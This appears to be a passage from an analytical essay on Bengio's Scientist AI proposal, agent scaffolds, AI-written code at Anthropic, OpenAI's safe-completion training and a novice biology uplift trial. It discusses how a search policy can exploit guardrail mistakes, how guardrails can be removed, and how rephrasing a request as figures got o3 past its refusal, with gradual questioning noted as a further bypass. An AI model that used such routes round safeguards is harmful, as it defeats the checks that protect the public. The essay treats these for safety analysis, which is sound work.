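To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues want access to the system regulated, but they are optimistic that two rules might be enough to make a public version safe. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form used only for known information in the training data, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

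The overview's example of a forbidden question is how an expert chemist would make LSD. Fact mode alone doesn't exclude this question. The mode separates "X is true" from "someone said X", so it prevents users from asking the system to continue a page from the chemist's notebook. But facts about the world include the plans people make and follow, so a true answer about what the chemist would do contains the recipe.

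An honest predictor makes the problem worse. A model that imitates internet text might give a plausible recipe that doesn't work, whereas the Scientist AI should give high probabilities only to the steps that a real expert would take. Asking about an expert is also another way to condition on success, so the user needn't suggest any steps.

The second rule removes that shortcut. Users could still ask what happens when they mix particular substances at a particular temperature, but they would need to know enough chemistry to choose the substances. They could also ask which series of reactions gives the highest yield of LSD. This question mentions no agent, and its answer is a complete recipe. Only the harm filter would stop it, and that filter assesses how dangerous an answer is, regardless of its form.

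The ban would also block many useful questions. In the table, the questions about LSD and carbon emissions come from the overview, and the others are further examples.

| Question | Is it about the behaviour of agents? | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| What would an expert chemist do to make LSD? | Yes | Blocks a dangerous recipe |
| What would a paramedic do about this burn? | Yes | Blocks good advice |
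| Does cooling a burn with water reduce the damage? | No | None |
| Will this policy lower carbon emissions? | Indirectly, because people and firms respond to it | Unclear |
| Will patients keep taking this drug for a year? | Yes | Blocks a useful forecast |

People who already know about cooling burns lose little under the ban, since they can ask about the water directly. The ban does more harm to someone who doesn't know what to ask, because much practical knowledge takes the form of what competent people do. It also hinders misuse most among people who know too little chemistry to suggest the steps themselves, so it has some value against amateurs but much less against a trained chemist.

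The question about carbon emissions is harder to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues present it as one of the system's main uses, but a carbon tax works by changing what drivers and companies do. A strict ban would exclude it, along with most questions about economics, epidemics and elections. A narrower ban might cover only questions about how a skilled person would reach a goal. That would allow the carbon question but still exclude the one about the paramedic, and it would encourage users to describe the same process without mentioning a person. The overview doesn't specify which questions a ban should cover.

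### From predictor to agent

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described how to turn an honest predictor into a policy for choosing actions. A program can query the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and construct the policy from the answers. This is the familiar method of scoring actions by P(goal | do(a)). Wiblin remarked that the ease of this conversion had once been a criticism of the plan, and Bengio agreed with him that the idea was now to do the conversion while keeping some of the original safety.

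He made the change partly because companies want agents, so a system that only answers questions might not replace the agents he considers dangerous. An agent could also choose experiments by how much information they were likely to yield, which would answer Wiblin's worry that a pure oracle can't find things out for itself. The March overview had described a system with no drive to resolve its uncertainty by acting on the world. In the later plan, the predictor still has no such drive, but people can add one through the scaffold.

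Bengio warned that a policy trained separately from its guardrail, using reinforcement learning, may discover harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He called a fully adversarial contest between the two hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. He would therefore use a single network as both policy and guardrail, so that developers control how both learn and can avoid training the policy to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system would reject actions whose risks it couldn't estimate reliably. He said the mathematics for the predictor could be extended to such an agent.

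This would remove one source of pressure on the guardrail, but choosing the best of many actions creates another. Suppose a program considers a million actions, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. Ten harmful actions then pass the check. If the program picked at random from the million, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking one of those ten. But if harmful shortcuts tend to achieve the user's goal best, the program will pick one of them, even if it hasn't learned to deceive anyone.

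The predictor's uncertainty estimates help only if they are high for those ten actions. Bengio and colleagues show that confident mistakes become rare with enough training, if the predictor converges as they assume. They add that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident about some unusual questions. A search through a huge number of actions will involve many such questions.

The search also weakens the argument for a small R_shell. For a predictor that only answers questions, the argument is that a harmful outcome requires many mistakes that line up by accident. But a planning program searches for the sequence of actions with the best forecasts, so it may choose one that combines unrelated mistakes. A single mistake may be enough if one of the available actions is catastrophic. Any extension of the theorem to agents would have to address this problem.

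The July paper places the safety of agents built on the predictor outside its scope and lists it as future work. In the interview, Bengio said that the version with agency might take years rather than months. Joint training and a cautious search might solve these problems, but so far he has described that argument without publishing it.

Wiblin also worried that an agent might still outwit a guardrail with less training than it had, and Bengio agreed. Wiblin doubted that the design would make AI more capable, as Bengio expects, because if it did, companies would have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio thought that competition left companies little attention for unfamiliar methods, and that few people in them understood the proposal because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also conceded that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. Either would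 take about as much work as changing "display" to "execute" in Karnofsky's tool.

### Answer type or training

Restricting the predictor to fact mode wouldn't make it safe if LawZero trained it with rewards for what its answers achieved. The system would still give only the probabilities of factual statements. But it could choose between 5 and 90 per cent for the bank according to which outcome earned more reward, and both answers would be accurate.

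If LawZero kept the neutral training but dropped fact mode, anyone could ask how the chemist works. The predictor would answer honestly and with no aim of its own, so the theorem would still apply, but the public would have the recipe. The training therefore protects against the AI's own aims, while the harm filter and control over who may ask provide most of the protection against misuse. The ban on questions about agents also makes some recipes harder for beginners to get.

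The type of answer still matters for training. Given a set of records and some starting assumptions, a statement has one correct probability, so developers can train a predictor towards it without considering what the answer will lead to. A request for a good plan has no such correct answer, because a plan is judged by its results. Training a system directly on plans would usually mean rewarding it for results, which LawZero wants to avoid. Developers can avoid rewarding the predictor for results by asking it for probabilities and using a scaffold to turn them into plans, but the scaffold then needs its own safety argument.

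## What deployed systems and a laboratory trial show

LawZero has not yet built its planning scaffold, but other developers have been putting language models into scaffolds since 2023. Their products show how much work it takes to turn answers into actions, and which answers companies still withhold. A biology laboratory trial adds some evidence about what people manage to do with the answers they get.

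### Why people wanted agents

The independent writer Gwern forecast in 2016 that agents would replace tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. People usually want something done, and advice is only a means to that. A driver, for example, would rather be driven than get excellent directions. Having a person approve every step also slows the work down. If approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. As the program improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

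Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes only a misclick.

Gwern also argued that agents become better at answering questions. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can try things and learn from the results, whereas a tool learns only from the data people give it. Gwern adds a proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting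 doesn't help. It also concerns only performance, so it doesn't show that agents would be as safe. He thought that laws and the fear of disasters might slow or even stop the move to agents in some places, but that the pressure for it would remain.

### The loop around the model

An early test of this forecast came in March 2023, when the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. Today's coding agents use the same basic method. Suppose a user tells one that the export button on a website has stopped working:

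1. The scaffold writes a prompt that contains the request, a list of commands it can carry out (such as reading a file or running a test) and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model continues the text with a command, for example to search the website's files for the word "export".
3. The scaffold recognises the command, asks the user for permission if its settings require this, and carries it out.
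4. The scaffold adds the result to the record and calls the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

After a few rounds, the model may have found the faulty line, replaced it, run a test, read the error message and tried another replacement, all by producing only text. We could describe each command as a one-step plan or as a forecast of what a good programmer would type next. Like the chess beginner who asked for one move at a time, the user gets the benefit of a long plan that nobody has written out.

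Auto-GPT normally asked the user to approve each command, but a single option at start-up turned this off. Yudkowsky's guess that a planner is one line of code away from an agent was therefore about right as a measure of programming work. It was a poor guide to how well the agent would perform. Early loops often repeated themselves or lost track of the goal, and small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will get through all of them without a mistake only 8 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it will do so 78 per cent of the time. (Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which improves both figures.)

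Models have since become much more reliable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 3 could in March 2024 complete about half the time software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do the same with tasks that take people 12 hours. The loop has stayed much the same, so most of the improvement presumably came from the models. But developers had also trained these models with rewards for completing tasks, so their success doesn't show how far a pure predictor would get in the same loop.

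### From suggested code to running code

Anthropic's engineering shows how an answer becomes an action. Code from an AI is only a suggestion until engineers merge it, which means adding it to the shared code from which the company builds its products. Once they merge it and a computer runs it, it has effects whether or not anyone has read it carefully.

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share was over 80 per cent. The amount of code each engineer merged had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste. An engineer who copies and pastes code also has to run the program, read the error and describe it to the model. The agent can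 repeat these steps many times without an engineer. The models also improved during this period, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise came from removing the engineer from these steps.

The 80 per cent figure is a share of the lines of code that reached production. Anthropic considers it conservative, because its system for identifying Claude's lines misses some and the other 20 per cent includes lines that other software generated automatically. But the number of lines doesn't measure their value. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

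More recently, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the average volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024. This may not be comparable with the earlier eightfold increase, which describes a typical engineer, because a few people running many agents at once could raise the average a lot. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that reaches production without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that no outside party has verified several of its figures.

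The company sells Claude Code, so it has a reason to present these numbers favourably. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Articles later that year reported that this had come true at Anthropic, but an outside analysis, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, concluded that it had not. Even if the current figures are much too high, a large software company now runs a great deal of code that began as a model's answer.

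Gwern's point about human approval applies here too. Suppose an engineer takes four hours to write a change and one hour to review it. If Claude writes the change instantly, the engineer can handle at most five times as many changes unless review also gets faster. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. A second copy of Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran this check on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website. The check is useful, but a company that relied on it to save time would miss many bugs and would again be asking an AI to summarise what an AI had proposed.

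Some of Anthropic's examples also support Gwern's claim that agents are better at finding things out. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The main result was a fact about which setting caused the crashes, but Claude had to act on the system to establish it. An oracle that had no access to the computers would have had to guess or give an engineer a list of experiments to run.

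Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. The model rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic did not report how well the same models do when they can't run the program, so these results don't show how much being able to run it helps.

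People at Anthropic still choose the goals, but the company tested whether Claude could make some of the choices within a project. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see what happened later in the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that always followed its own suggestions would therefore avoid some human mistakes but make new ones.

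### How companies limit dangerous answers

A company that sells plans and programs can't prevent misuse by refusing to provide them. OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this method. They sent OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the request that asked it to determine certain values, but refused the one that began "Tell me how to". The researchers blame the method's reliance on intent. The example is also a small case of conversion, because o3 gave as figures the details it refused to give as instructions.

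Their new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. If a subject is sensitive but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, explains why and suggests an alternative. Further training then rewards each answer by

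r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety rules, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers. The table uses made-up scores for four possible answers to a risky question.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
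| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview that includes a borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Full instructions get zero reward, however helpful they are, and the overview gets a higher reward than the bare refusal. The last row shows a weakness in multiplying the scores. A slightly unsafe answer can get the highest reward if its extra detail adds enough helpfulness, so the formula doesn't by itself enforce the strict limit the researchers describe.

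OpenAI now judges answers about crime by whether they would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step procedures and help with fixing a failed attempt count towards this. If a user asks which methods car thieves find most effective, for example, OpenAI's model should give only a broad overview of commonly known ones. The Scientist AI proposal would ban this question from its public fact mode, because it concerns the behaviour of agents. If users clearly state that they want to hurt someone, OpenAI's model should refuse them even general information that it would give to anyone else.

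Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users, with another model grading the answers. In their controlled comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, the one with the new training gave safe answers more often when a request could have been either innocent or harmful. The two models were about equally safe on clearly innocent and clearly malicious requests. GPT-5 improved on o3 by 9 percentage points on the ambiguous requests and 10 on the malicious ones, but it differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training.

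The models' remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 requests about biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. Human reviewers who didn't have OpenAI's rules broadly agreed with the automatic grades. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old one's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the old one more helpful in 30 per cent.

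The company was testing its own method, although the human reviewers provide some independent support. The researchers also graded each answer separately, so the results don't show what happens when a user asks a long series of general questions, each slightly more specific than the last. A limit on detail is as vulnerable to such a series as a limit on answer type. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which makes a model's refusals more informative without changing which requests it refuses.

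OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes a "chain of command" for deciding between conflicting instructions. According to TheZvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition from the same year, the rules about dangerous information are at the top of this chain, above any request from a developer or user. The rules forbid the model to produce such information itself but let it transform text that the user supplies, for instance by translating it. The model may therefore be allowed to write sentences in a translation that it couldn't write in an answer. This makes sense if the aim is to limit what the AI adds to the user's knowledge, though a user who couldn't read the original would learn a good deal from the translation.

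Anthropic's rules for its customers concern what people do with the answers. Its *Usage policy update*, which took effect in September 2025, forbids malicious attacks on computers and networks but allows work that improves security, such as looking for weaknesses in a system with the owner's consent. A May 2026 version of the policy, kept by ConductAtlas in its records of companies' terms, forbids customers to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to get around controls on the materials for them. A customer who used a purely factual answer for one of these forbidden purposes would break the rules just as much as one who used a plan.

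The next table compares examples from Yuan and colleagues and from Anthropic's policy update. For each type of answer, the companies accept one example and reject another.

| Answer | Type | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A broad overview of how car thieves work | Fact | OpenAI allows it |
| The exact current for igniting a firework material | Fact | GPT-5 withholds it |
| A checklist of what to ask a firework supplier | Plan | GPT-5 offers it |
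| Detailed instructions for a crime | Plan | OpenAI forbids it |
| A program that tests a computer system for its owner | Code | Anthropic allows it |
| A program for breaking into someone else's system | Code | Anthropic forbids it |

These rules are harder to apply than a ban on plans and code, because someone has to judge how much an answer would help or whether a system's owner has really agreed. Their advantage is that rewording a plan as a fact doesn't change how much it helps. If o3 had followed such a rule perfectly, both requests about the firework material would have had the same result.

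People do try to get round the rules. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyber attacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The report covers only attempts that Anthropic noticed, so it can't show how often users got dangerous help or how often they then managed to use it.

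### From instructions to laboratory work

A computer can carry out a program with almost no further effort, but many other plans require manual work, materials and practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help with such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

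The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors didn't know which group each participant was in. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous answers. Participants could ask for complete instructions as well as facts.

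The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so, compared with five who had only the internet. The table also gives the results for growing cells, the task on which language models seemed to help most.

| Result | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
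| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

If language models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in their favour as large as the one in the second row about 6 per cent of the time. That falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, which the gap among regular attenders met. People with language models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

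Few people completed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It suggests that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed if they also had language models, but the true number could plausibly be from 15 to 52. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each stage of a longer project would be wrong, because the same statistical model estimated that language models make completing all three core tasks only about 1.3 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

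The small difference on the main measure is weak evidence that language models don't help. The researchers designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of partial progress, as the language-model group was ahead in completions at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded.

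Some participants failed because the models' text was wrong. On one task, the models often suggested incorrect materials and genetic sequences. Participants who used the models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A novice may not know enough to notice such mistakes or ask a better question.

Correct instructions can also leave out what people most need to learn. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. Participants who used language models more intensively were not clearly better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while people without access became more confident that the models would have helped them.

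The trial compared language models with the internet, a good alternative of the kind claim 2 requires. Both groups could find written procedures, so the trial measured only what the models added. The result suggests that a rule against plans would have made little difference to how many of these novices finished. The rule might matter more for information that isn't already online, or for people who can recognise a good procedure and carry it out. Hong and colleagues point to other studies in which AI helped trained researchers work faster.

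The trial also made the work easier than a real project would be, because it provided a working laboratory and separated the tasks from one another. Participants mostly used models that are now old, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current AI could do. They also mention that future systems might connect language models to automated laboratory equipment. A written procedure would then be more like a program, which someone could run without the skills the novices lacked.
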